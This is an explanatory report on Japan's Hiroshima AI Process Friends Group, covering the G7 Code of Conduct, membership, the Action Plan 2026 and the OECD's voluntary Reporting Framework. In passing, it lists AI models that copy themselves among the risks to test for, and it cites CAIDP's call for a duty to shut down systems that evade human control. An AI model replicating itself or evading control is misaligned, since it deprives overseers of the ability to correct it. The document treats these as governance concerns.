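# The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group

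## What the Friends Group is and what its members endorse

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a voluntary group of governments, led by Japan, that supports the principles and code of conduct for artificial intelligence that the G7 agreed on in 2023. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan, launched it in Paris on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions and had 66 in March 2026, by its own count (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a white paper chapter published in July 2026 by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), gives no later figure. MIC runs the group's meetings and website.

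The G7 is a forum of seven large industrialised democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. The chair rotates among the members each year, and Japan held it in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that does economic research and drafts common standards for public policy. It has 38 member countries, most of them rich.

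Most of what these two bodies have produced on AI is soft law, meaning agreed rules of conduct that carry no legal obligation or penalty, though a company that ignores them may damage its reputation. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025), a study of international AI governance documents, classes the Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's recommendation on AI as soft law, and contrasts both with binding instruments such as the European Union's AI Act.

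### From the Hiroshima summit to the policy framework

When the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, they told their ministers to work out a common approach to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. The work that followed is called the Hiroshima AI Process. OECD staff first wrote a report on the risks and opportunities that G7 members saw in the technology, and the ministers welcomed the report in September.

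In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed two new texts, the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the Code. They also gave their ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider framework, and told them to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society inside and outside the G7.

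The G7's digital ministers (2023) endorsed that framework, formally the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, at an online meeting on 1 December, and the leaders approved it later that month. It has four parts: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and a set of joint projects, including a competition for ideas to counter disinformation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first policy package on human-centred AI that the G7's leaders had agreed to. The ministers called it the first "successful" international framework of its type. The success at that point was the agreement itself, since no developer had yet reported on what it was doing under the Code.

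The Friends Group originated in the ministers' work plan for 2024. One item in the plan was to approach partner governments and "broaden support" for the Guiding Principles and the Code. Another was to find a way to monitor the companies that committed to the Code, which led to the Reporting Framework, an OECD questionnaire that opened in February 2025.

### The eleven actions of the Code of Conduct

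The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to companies, universities, charities and public bodies that build the most advanced AI systems. These systems include foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build chatbots and other products. The Code's eleven actions fall into four groups by purpose.

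| Purpose | Actions, with their numbers in the Code |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release (1); find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release (2) |
| Openness | Publish what a system can do, where it fails and what it is suited to (3); share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academics (4); adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management (5) |
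| Safeguards | Protect systems against intruders and insiders (6); develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated content (7); help to develop technical standards and adopt them (10); manage the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |
| Research and public benefit | Give priority to research on reducing risks (8); give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education (9) |

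Take a company that is about to release a new model. Under the first action it would test the model in a secure environment, at several points and above all before release, using independent outsiders as well as its own staff. Red-teaming is one of the methods on the G7's list: testers play the part of an attacker and try to make the system do something harmful. They would pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

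- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive hacking;
- harm to health and safety, including through control of physical systems or critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, for instance through disinformation;
- a chain reaction from a single event that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

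The company would then reduce the risks it had found. It would keep records of its datasets, processes and design decisions so that someone could later trace a fault to its source, and it would keep its technical documentation up to date. Under the third action, the company would publish a report with every significant new release, and the report would include details of its safety evaluations and red-teaming results.

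The list is fairly demanding, but companies still make most of the hard judgements themselves. The G7 did not specify particular tests, a score that a model has to reach, or an outside body to see the results before release. The Code's introduction rules out systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it gives no way to measure "substantial", and companies are expected to attend to the seven risks only "as appropriate". Two companies could test similar models with very different rigour and both believe in good faith that they had carried out the first action.

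The Code's wording also varies in strength. Organisations "should" do most things, "are encouraged" to do others, such as putting copyright safeguards in place, and "commit" to act in a few passages, although any commitment is voluntary. The only "must" applies to states, which must abide by their existing obligations under human rights law.

The Guiding Principles exist in two versions. The October 2023 version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has the same eleven headings as the Code but much less detail under them. It omits, for example, the Code's list of seven risks and its list of what a transparency report should contain. It is firmer than the Code in one place, because it states that developers "should" support appropriate transparency about their training datasets, whereas the Code includes this among several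 measures they "could" take.

In December 2023, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extended the eleven principles to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". The G7 conceded that only developers can apply some of them. For example, a hospital that uses a commercial chatbot has no model of its own to secure. The G7 therefore added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use, with such users in mind. Under this principle, people and organisations should improve their own digital literacy and, where they can, that of others, and should share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

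### The launch in Paris

Five months later, Japan chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, and Kishida announced the Friends Group at a side event there that lasted about twenty minutes. In his speech, *Opening Remarks by KISHIDA Fumio, Prime Minister of Japan*, Kishida (2024) argued that AI affects all of humanity and that many countries therefore need a common understanding of how to develop and use it. He described the group as a voluntary arrangement among countries "supporting the spirit" of what the G7 had begun in Hiroshima. He said Japan and the other members would work to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, and would promote cooperation so that people everywhere could benefit from safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

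Kishida also said the Hiroshima AI Process had already helped reduce specific risks of generative AI, but he gave no example. His two most concrete promises committed only Japan, which would set up a Tokyo centre for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative for applied AI projects, and support technology for verifying who created a piece of content.

Four other people spoke, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, promised that the OECD would keep contributing. Alejandro Encinas Nájera, a trade official from Mexico, and Grace Fu, a minister from Singapore, said their governments were willing to take an active part. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined online. He praised the Guiding Principles and the Code, and said he hoped that the developing and emerging economies of the Global South would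 help carry the group's work forward. Altman was the only speaker who ran a company that builds advanced AI and could therefore put the Code into practice directly.

The 49 countries and regions that joined had agreed only to be named on a list, and nothing Kishida announced regulates anyone. Some press coverage made the event sound more significant, including The Standard's *Japan's Kishida unveils a framework for global regulation of generative AI*, which reported that they had "signed up".

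### What a government does by joining

By joining, a government declares that it supports the "spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process. Members "support" the spirit in Kishida's speech and "endorse" it in *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the official wording always refers to the spirit rather than the text. This is weaker than the G7 work plan's aim, which was support for the Guiding Principles and the Code themselves. It leaves a government free to approve of the general direction while disliking a particular action or preferring to write stricter rules of its own. The Code allows for such rules, since the G7 offered it for organisations to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches.

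Member governments also do not take on the Code's eleven actions as their own duties. The G7 wrote the Code for organisations, and AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the private sector. A ministry cannot red-team a model that it did not build, so when Kishida spoke of "implementing" the Code, he can only have meant indirect steps for most governments, such as urging companies to follow it or borrowing from it for national guidelines. The group's chair lists more modest activities in *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*, a set of slides on digital governance (Iida, 2025). Members meet online and in person to share information and exchange views on AI policy, and the group also works with industry and academia.

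No founding document for the Friends Group has come to light, though groups of states usually have one. Neither the *News & Updates* page nor the *Supporters* (2025) page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications contains a charter, a procedure for joining or leaving, a budget, or a reporting requirement. The news page lists new members in dated one-line notices: Kenya on 14 May 2024, Brunei and Nigeria on 30 May, and Israel on 9 June. The notices don't give admission criteria or indicate who decides.

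No separate secretariat appears on the public record. In practice MIC does that work, and the contact point in its *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) is the ministry's Office of AI Policy. Iida, the chair, is an adviser to the same ministry. MIC has stated in writing that the Partners' Community, the companies and other bodies that support the group's work, bears no costs or duties. It has published no such statement about governments, but the group's latest plan of work describes everything in it as voluntary, and it seems unlikely that governments have accepted hidden obligations.

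Joining the Friends Group does not involve a treaty, so there is nothing for governments to ratify or parliaments to vote on. By contrast, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a briefing on international developments by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a government signs the convention when its domestic preparations are complete, and the convention enters into force once five countries, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The parties must then keep measures in place to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan signed in February 2025.

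The OECD AI Principles are more closely related to the group and easier to confuse with it, because the OECD adopted a revised version of them at the same Paris meeting. They date from 2019 and are also soft law. But a country that adheres to them declares support for a specific text on matters such as transparency and accountability, and adherence has a practical effect that Friends Group membership lacks. According to the same MIC briefing, an organisation may use the Reporting Framework if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country, or a country that has declared adherence to the OECD AI Principles. Friends Group membership does not qualify, so under these rules a government could publicly support the Hiroshima AI Process while its own companies had no right to report on how they apply the Code. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a January 2026 report on the framework includes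 a recommendation that the OECD open it to more Friends Group countries.

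## The case for the group and the work it does

Supporters of the Friends Group see its lack of obligations as an advantage. Yuko Harayama, who heads GPAI's Tokyo centre, gave the closing speech at the group's first in-person meeting in February 2025. According to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), Harayama said that voluntary involvement, with nothing legally binding, made the group unique among the many international frameworks on AI. (NICT is a Japanese public research institute for communications technology.)

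Such a group can form quickly. Japan launched it five months after the policy framework, and membership rose from 49 to 55 by the February 2025 meeting. It had reached 58 by October, when MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) named Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt as the newest members. Membership reached 66 the following March. A treaty that each country had to ratify would probably have grown more slowly. But fast growth is easy when joining requires so little, and the totals don't show what governments do after joining.

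Loose terms also suit countries at very different stages of AI development. The group includes both the United States, home to several of the largest AI developers, and Laos. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) reports that its minister, Chea Vandeth, gave a keynote speech on Cambodia's experience with AI at the March 2026 meeting. He also met Japan's communications minister to discuss digital infrastructure, cybersecurity and training under a memorandum the two countries had signed in January. For a government with few AI specialists, that sort of access may matter more than the principles.

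Another reason for joining, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, was that the group would help "diverse Indo-Pacific voices" contribute to the discussion of AI. The department also noted that the G7's framework was consistent with existing Australian policy, so membership apparently required no change at home.

The OECD values the Hiroshima AI Process mostly for what governments and companies can learn from it. At a forum in June 2025, OECD economist Lucia Russo said the process mattered because companies had to show what they were doing about principles as well as commit to them, which let governments and other companies learn from their answers (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*, 2025). Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised Japan's government, extends this argument to the whole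 process in the talk *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. Takemi argues that several years of questionnaires, consultations and meetings gave the participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. The evidence in the talk is chiefly a list of the meetings and reports, which makes the shared vocabulary plausible but doesn't show that any ministry now works differently.

Companies have a commercial version of the case. Wilson White, a Google vice-president, said in a podcast interview that good governance builds trust, which leads people to adopt AI, according to a summary by the Asian Productivity Organization (APO), *APO Hosts GAIA Podcast with Google VP* (2026). Google and the APO, an intergovernmental body based in Tokyo, are both partners of the group. Nearly everyone who has made the case publicly works for a member government or a partner, or on the process itself,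 so the group's activities are a better test of the case than their endorsements.

### The two meetings in Tokyo

The Friends Group has met twice in person, both times at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo. Members also meet online in between, but the detailed public accounts are of the Tokyo meetings.

About 40 countries and regions, including the G7, sent senior officials to the first meeting on 27 and 28 February 2025. The officials were of director-general level, the civil servants who typically run a ministry's bureaus. MIC's *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), a short set of slides, lists Japan's aims. Japan wanted closer ties with countries beyond the G7, including developing ones, and wanted to teach officials from developing countries about AI policy and the Hiroshima AI Process. It also hoped to persuade more AI developers to use the Reporting Framework, so that the Code of Conduct would have some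 practical effect.

The first day was mostly speeches and site visits. On the second, members presented their AI policies and discussed the technology's opportunities and risks, according to MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*. The main concrete outcome was the launch of the Partners' Community. MIC also reported that those present strongly supported Japan's leadership in AI governance, a diplomatic gain for the host.

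The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2026. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports 190 participants. They came from 34 of the 66 members, counting Japan, and from Brazil, which attended as an observer. Thirty-two of the 38 partner organisations took part.

Nine members sent a representative of ministerial level: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. MIC seems to have used "ministerial" broadly, since the Norwegian speaker it names was a state secretary, a post below minister. Japan was the only G7 country among the nine.

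Turnout therefore fell from nearly three-quarters of members to about half while the group grew. A single meeting is weak evidence, and the long flight to Tokyo may have discouraged some governments from attending. Still, the number of members is a poor guide to how many governments are active.

Besides the speeches, the second meeting included about three hours of discussion in four rooms, with moderators from the OECD, the World Bank, Singapore's government and the University of Tokyo. MIC presents the Action Plan 2026 as the product of the two-day meeting. Yet MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, a one-page outline written before the closing ceremony, already lists the organisations leading each project. Much of the plan was probably prepared in advance from contributions sent in by members and partners.

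### The Partners' Community

The Partners' Community began with 16 members:

- seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank);
- five American ones (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce);
- SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on AI risk management;
- the OECD, the World Bank and the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), which runs Japan's foreign aid projects.

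Ten more had joined by October 2025, including Anthropic, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and there were 38 by March 2026.

MIC asks partners to attend the group's meetings and provide information to member governments. Partners are meant to help those governments understand and apply the Hiroshima AI Process, and to encourage AI developers to use the Reporting Framework. MIC has stated that partners take on no obligations, so a company can join without reporting on its own models.

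This arrangement gives officials access to people who build and test AI systems, whose expertise many ministries lack. It also gives companies access to officials who may later regulate them or buy from them. At the March 2026 meeting, Google, Microsoft, NEC and Salesforce were among eight organisations with exhibition stands.

### What the Action Plan 2026 contains

The Action Plan covers one year and has two headings, AI governance and the social deployment of AI. "Social deployment" means using AI in fields such as health and education. The table shows who leads each item, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group.

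| Heading | Project | Governments in the lead | Others in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework | Japan, Thailand | OECD |
| AI governance | Seminars, round tables and practical sessions | Japan, Egypt, Singapore | Ten partners, including Anthropic, Google and SaferAI |
| AI governance | Information about governance on websites | None | Ten partners, including Fujitsu, Microsoft and UNDP |
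| AI governance | Group study of interoperability | Japan, Singapore | Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea |
| Social deployment | Examples of AI use and policy, mostly on websites | Japan | OpenAI, Salesforce and other partners; GPAI's expert centres |
| Social deployment | AI Academy courses in Japan | Japan | World Bank |
| Social deployment | Programmes for young people with a talent for AI | None | APO, JICA, Microsoft; GPAI's expert centres |

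Interoperability is how much meeting one country's AI rules helps an organisation meet another's. Part of the study compares the Code of Conduct with guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

Only four of the 66 members lead anything, and Japan is the only government in charge of work under the second heading. Partners supply most of the rest, and many of their contributions, described in an annex to the plan, were already under way. Anthropic lists its existing Transparency Hub, its index of how people use AI and its safety policy. KDDI lists an AI security website it had already set up. Autodesk describes what it has done "to date", including providing free software for students. UNDP includes a target of one trillion dollars in economic growth by 2035, which belongs to a far larger programme than anything the Friends Group runs.

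Other entries describe new events or publications. Adobe proposed a seminar for the second half of 2026 on labels that record an image's origin and edits. SaferAI planned a workshop in the first half of the year on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI. Singapore offered sessions on chatbot safety and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security specialists, proposed a round table. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and training organisation, promised a web page on the Hiroshima AI Process, a webinar and coverage in its newsletter.

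### What has been delivered

Some projects have produced visible results. CAIDP's web page, CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, is online, with a timeline and a collection of official documents.

JICA had promised to expand an online course it ran for the Global South in 2025. It now promotes a free course in AI and data science from a University of Tokyo laboratory. The April 2026 session attracted more than 25,000 participants from Global South countries, according to JICA's *Invitation to GCI World 2026 September* (2026). That figure counts participants, and many people who start free online courses don't finish them. The next session was due to start on 17 September.

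The Asian Productivity Organization (APO) runs a programme called Genuine AI Action that is more closely tied to the group. APO's *What Is APO GAIA?* presents it as a way of supporting the Hiroshima AI Process through podcasts, panel discussions, internships and a summit in October or November 2026. The Action Plan promised "bi-weekly" podcast episodes, but the later website promises monthly ones. *APO GAIA Advances International Cooperation on AI Readiness, Safety, and Talent Development* (2026) reports that APO held its second public symposium on 30 July and chose Indonesia for the internship pilot, but was still preparing the summit at that point. It also identifies Yukio Teramura, a senior MIC official, as head of the Hiroshima AI Process Secretariat. In April, Teramura had told APO that MIC valued partners with working experience in developing countries, according to *APO Secretariat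 and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications Collaborate* (2026).

Credit is harder to assign for the student communities that GPAI's expert centres support. The plan includes a commitment to help set them up in the Global South, which may help the network spread, but the plan did not create the network. NICT's *Results of the Mini-Innovation Workshop with Student Participation from 7 Countries* (2026) reports that students from seven countries had already met in New Delhi on 18 February, a month before the plan came out.

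The AI Academy is the most important gap. The World Bank announced it at the March meeting, with courses planned in Japan for Friends Group members. Its forerunner was the Digital Academy, a week of training in Tokyo in December 2024 for which about 70 people from 21 countries registered. MIC's *Results of the Digital Academy in Collaboration with the World Bank* (2024) traces that event to an agreement of April 2023, so the two organisations were planning such training before the Friends Group existed.

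In slides from May 2026, the World Bank (2026) still listed an AI Academy for government policymakers among its planned deliverables. Other slides from that month, on the World Bank (2026) centre in South Korea, schedule an AI Academy for October, but that centre works with Korean institutions and the event is not the course promised in Japan. No public report of the Japanese course had been found by early December.

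The same is true of Adobe's seminar, SaferAI's workshop, ISACA's round table and Singapore's sessions on chatbots and agents. Small events often leave little trace online, and the plan's year runs until March 2027. MIC has not published a progress report that shows whether these events have taken place.

### Thailand's workshops with the OECD

Thailand's contribution is the best-documented example of the group's work. It was meant to help the OECD build its AI Policy Toolkit, an online resource for governments that want to turn the OECD AI Principles into policy.

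The first workshop took place on 6 August 2025 at the Japanese ambassador's residence in Bangkok. Twenty senior policymakers and AI experts from Southeast Asia worked in small groups on the problems they faced at home, according to the OECD's *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*. They reported too little good data in local languages, weak arrangements for sharing data, and dependence on foreign companies for computing power. They also found it hard to design public funding for AI research when the technology changes faster than governments can plan. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) said the workshop was meant to encourage countries in the region to "co-create" global policies on AI governance.

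The second workshop followed on 30 and 31 March 2026, two weeks after the Action Plan listed it. Thailand's foreign ministry and the OECD hosted it, with support from Japan and the United Kingdom (OECD, 2026). By then the toolkit was nearly finished, and officials could try it. It consists of a self-assessment for governments, a research assistant that searches AI policies from around the world, and fact sheets based on OECD analysis (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). Amazon Web Services and Microsoft described their experience, and other sessions covered AI safety and the use of AI in schools and healthcare.

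A government that relies on foreign computing power, for example, could use the self-assessment to identify that dependence as a priority, then search for what others have done about it. The OECD released the first version in June 2026. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* reports that interviews and workshops in Latin America and Africa also contributed to it.

The project met its deadline and produced a toolkit that officials can use, but it is less clear how much of this is due to the Friends Group. The work began seven months before the Action Plan, the toolkit is based on the OECD's principles rather than the Code of Conduct, and neither the OECD nor Japan's foreign ministry mentioned the Friends Group in its account of the second workshop. The workshops would very likely have gone ahead without the group. It is also unknown whether any Southeast Asian government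 has changed a policy because of the toolkit.

### From safety rules to AI deployment

The group's aims have widened since 2024. The aims for the February 2025 meeting largely concerned the G7's rules, although there was already some interest in development more broadly. In closing remarks at the meeting, Akiko Ikuina, a parliamentary vice-minister, said the process was moving from making rules to implementing them, and promised developing countries help with their "AI environments" as well as governance. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises the remarks in *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025).

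A year later the use of AI had become a main theme. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister since October 2025, said the second meeting would be on the "utilization" of AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*. In a message to the meeting, she called AI a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). She said Japan would help each country develop AI suited to its language and culture, train specialists, carry out joint research and work on local problems. Ensuring the safety of AI came last on her list, although she also spoke of reducing risks.

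The programme for visiting officials reflects commercial interests. Japan's foreign ministry invited AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries for a week that began with the Friends Group meeting. They then attended four pitch and networking sessions with Japanese start-ups and visited a drone manufacturer and a telecommunications company, according to the ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). The ministry said the aim was to build networks and understanding of Japan's AI industry. It did not mention exports, but arranging sales pitches to foreign officials is, at least in part, export promotion.

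A fair objection is that this dilutes the original purpose. The G7 wrote the Code of Conduct in response to the risks of generative AI, but SaferAI's workshop is the only item in the Action Plan's annex devoted to large-scale risks from the most advanced systems. If websites, courses and product demonstrations all count as progress, the group can report progress even if no developer tests its models more carefully.

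Supporters can reply that poorer members need skills and equipment before they can apply any rules. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) estimates that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that under one percent of ChatGPT use is in low-income countries. At the June 2025 forum, Abhishek Singh, an Indian technology official, similarly argued that governments need the capacity to test AI systems before agreed principles can have much effect, and that the Global South needs better access to computing power and data. The widening also has some basis in the Code, whose ninth action already covers AI for health and education.

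The reply makes a convincing case for training, but much of the training on offer teaches people to use AI. JICA's course teaches data science. Under the plan, the AI Academy would cover skills, infrastructure, applications in local languages and "small AI", the World Bank's term for affordable tools that run on ordinary devices. The plan does not mention teaching officials to test a model or judge a company's safety report. The Thai workshops fit the argument better because they gave officials practice in making policy.

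## Whether voluntary support changes what companies and governments do

Governments that join the Friends Group accept no duties, companies that ignore the Code of Conduct face no penalty, and nobody has to check what a company reports about itself. Sceptics can fairly say that developers could carry on as before. The reporting system may reach the companies that need it least, because those that already test their models carefully lose little by reporting and careless ones can stay away.

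CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, wants binding rules. In a statement to G7 leaders in June 2025, it welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process and the first company reports, but argued that voluntary commitments would not provide the "legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. It also called for a ban on AI systems that violate human rights, and for a duty to shut down any system that evades human control.

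Supporters reply that if companies answer the same questions in public, customers and rivals can compare them, which gives a company with weak answers a reason to improve. Salesforce makes a version of this argument in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Supporters also argue that governments can learn from voluntary rules and later make the useful ones compulsory. The OECD similarly treats voluntary openness as a supplement to regulation. Neither argument contradicts CAIDP's demand for law, but both depend on how companies and governments behave.

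### From questionnaire to publication

The OECD tested the Reporting Framework's questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The G7 finalised the questions that December, two months before the framework opened.

The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, covering the Code's eleven actions. Companies answered in their own words and at any length. A developer might describe how it red-teams a model, who can delay a release and how it labels AI-generated images. The developer then attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes the whole report online. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first round of reporting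 for two American policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check before publication that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not "assess or verify the substance", so a company could accurately describe a poor testing programme and still pass. Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear on a public list, but the OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

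The OECD's nearest thing to a penalty is removing an organisation from the list. Grounds for removal include failing to report for more than a year, knowingly giving inaccurate information, and acting in a way that does not match the report. Removal could embarrass a well-known company. But the published rules do not specify who would look for a mismatch, and OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so the OECD would probably depend on a journalist, a researcher or an employee to expose one. It is also unclear whether annual reporting is still required, because the pilot's rules require a new report every 12 months, but in announcing the revised version the OECD (2026) only invited annual updates.

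### Who has reported

The OECD replaced the questionnaire with version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small companies, has separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, and covers AI agents. Some questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which makes answers easier to compare. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, analyses the first 31 reports, which form a new round and are separate from the earlier total.

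| Date | Organisations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 17 or 19 | CAIDP; MIC |
| June 2025 | 20 | MIC |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Bogen and colleagues |
| May 2026 | 25 | MIC |
| June to September 2026 (version 2.0) | 31 | OECD |

The two figures for April 2025 probably differ because of timing. CAIDP names 17 organisations for 22 April, and the OECD had published 19 reports by the beginning of May.

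Twenty of the 25 first-round reporters came from G7 countries. According to the annex by Bogen and colleagues, Japan had nine, the United States seven, and Germany and Canada two each, while France, Italy and the United Kingdom had none. South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had one each, and the remaining reporter was the Indian company Infosys. Friends Group members outside the G7 therefore supplied at most five reports.

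The eligibility rules are part of the reason. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) might qualify after all, because the European Union itself adheres to the OECD AI Principles. But no organisation from Australia or Singapore had reported either, though neither country was among the 13.

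Seven of the 31 organisations in the second round are Japanese, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Japan also had seven in April 2025, and nine in the first round as a whole.

Participation is growing faster than it did under the first version, which had attracted only 20 organisations after about four months. It is still short of the more than 50 organisations that pledged at the launch to report. Many of those were French, including the model developer Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP, and the launch took place in Paris while France chaired the G7. Recruitment by the host country probably explains their pledges better than the Friends Group does. Organisations that have not yet reported have until 15 January 2027 to be included in the OECD's next full analysis.

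### What the reports show about companies

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 reports. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools for studying how models behave (OECD press release, 2025). Larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and often gave clients information directly in contracts (MLex, *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says*, 2025).

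Twenty organisations that chose to report cannot represent the industry, and a single round of reports cannot show whether anyone's practices improved. This evidence is too limited to support the OECD's view that the results were a sign of a "cultural shift" towards voluntary transparency.

The second round produced more precise findings. According to OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks. Only eight describe assessments of the whole system, including an agent's tools, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees, so such an assessment does not require a large safety department.

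Six organisations therefore work with agents but report no specific practice for identifying the risks. Because the individual reports are public, a customer or journalist could find out which six and ask them why. Supporters argue that this kind of scrutiny changes what companies do, but it depends on someone asking and on the company caring about the answer.

First-round reports were much harder to use in this way. Bogen and colleagues read 24 of them, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which companies can later change or delete.

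The content was a bigger problem than the format. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so readers usually could not tell how often the tests found dangerous behaviour. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under the heaviest public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and directed readers to documents they had already published.

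Companies don't necessarily want closer comparison. OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* introduces work by University of Tokyo researchers, who interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations. The researchers had proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but Bogen and colleagues note that the idea met with objections. This is a problem for the supporters' case, because companies are unlikely to feel much pressure if nobody can compare their reports.

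There is better evidence for a less visible effect inside companies. Organisations told the OECD that reporting had helped them coordinate and build skills, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. Bogen and colleagues also found that the questionnaire could help a company clarify responsibilities and find gaps in its policies. This is plausible because a company trying to answer might discover that no one can say who would approve a risky release. But the evidence comes largely from organisations that volunteered, and better organisation does not always lead to safer models.

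The review by Bogen and colleagues has ties to companies it discusses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the review's writers has since joined Amazon Web Services. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings, and the review's criticisms are unflattering to large developers.

Few outsiders seem to use the reports. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, although the researchers recruited them through professional networks and AI mailing lists. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on the framework's design had submitted a report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments should take good reports into account when they buy AI systems or award funding. That would give companies a financial reason to report well, without a new law.

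### Whether national rules have changed

Japan offers the clearest link between the Hiroshima AI Process and national policy. Its AI Act came fully into force in September 2025, and on 19 December the government adopted a guideline under Article 13 of the Act. According to slides from MIC's AI governance panel, the guideline follows the intent of "international norms", which the slides' summary does not specify, and encourages everyone who develops or uses AI to act responsibly of their own accord. The Act has led to more voluntary guidance but has not made the Code of Conduct compulsory.

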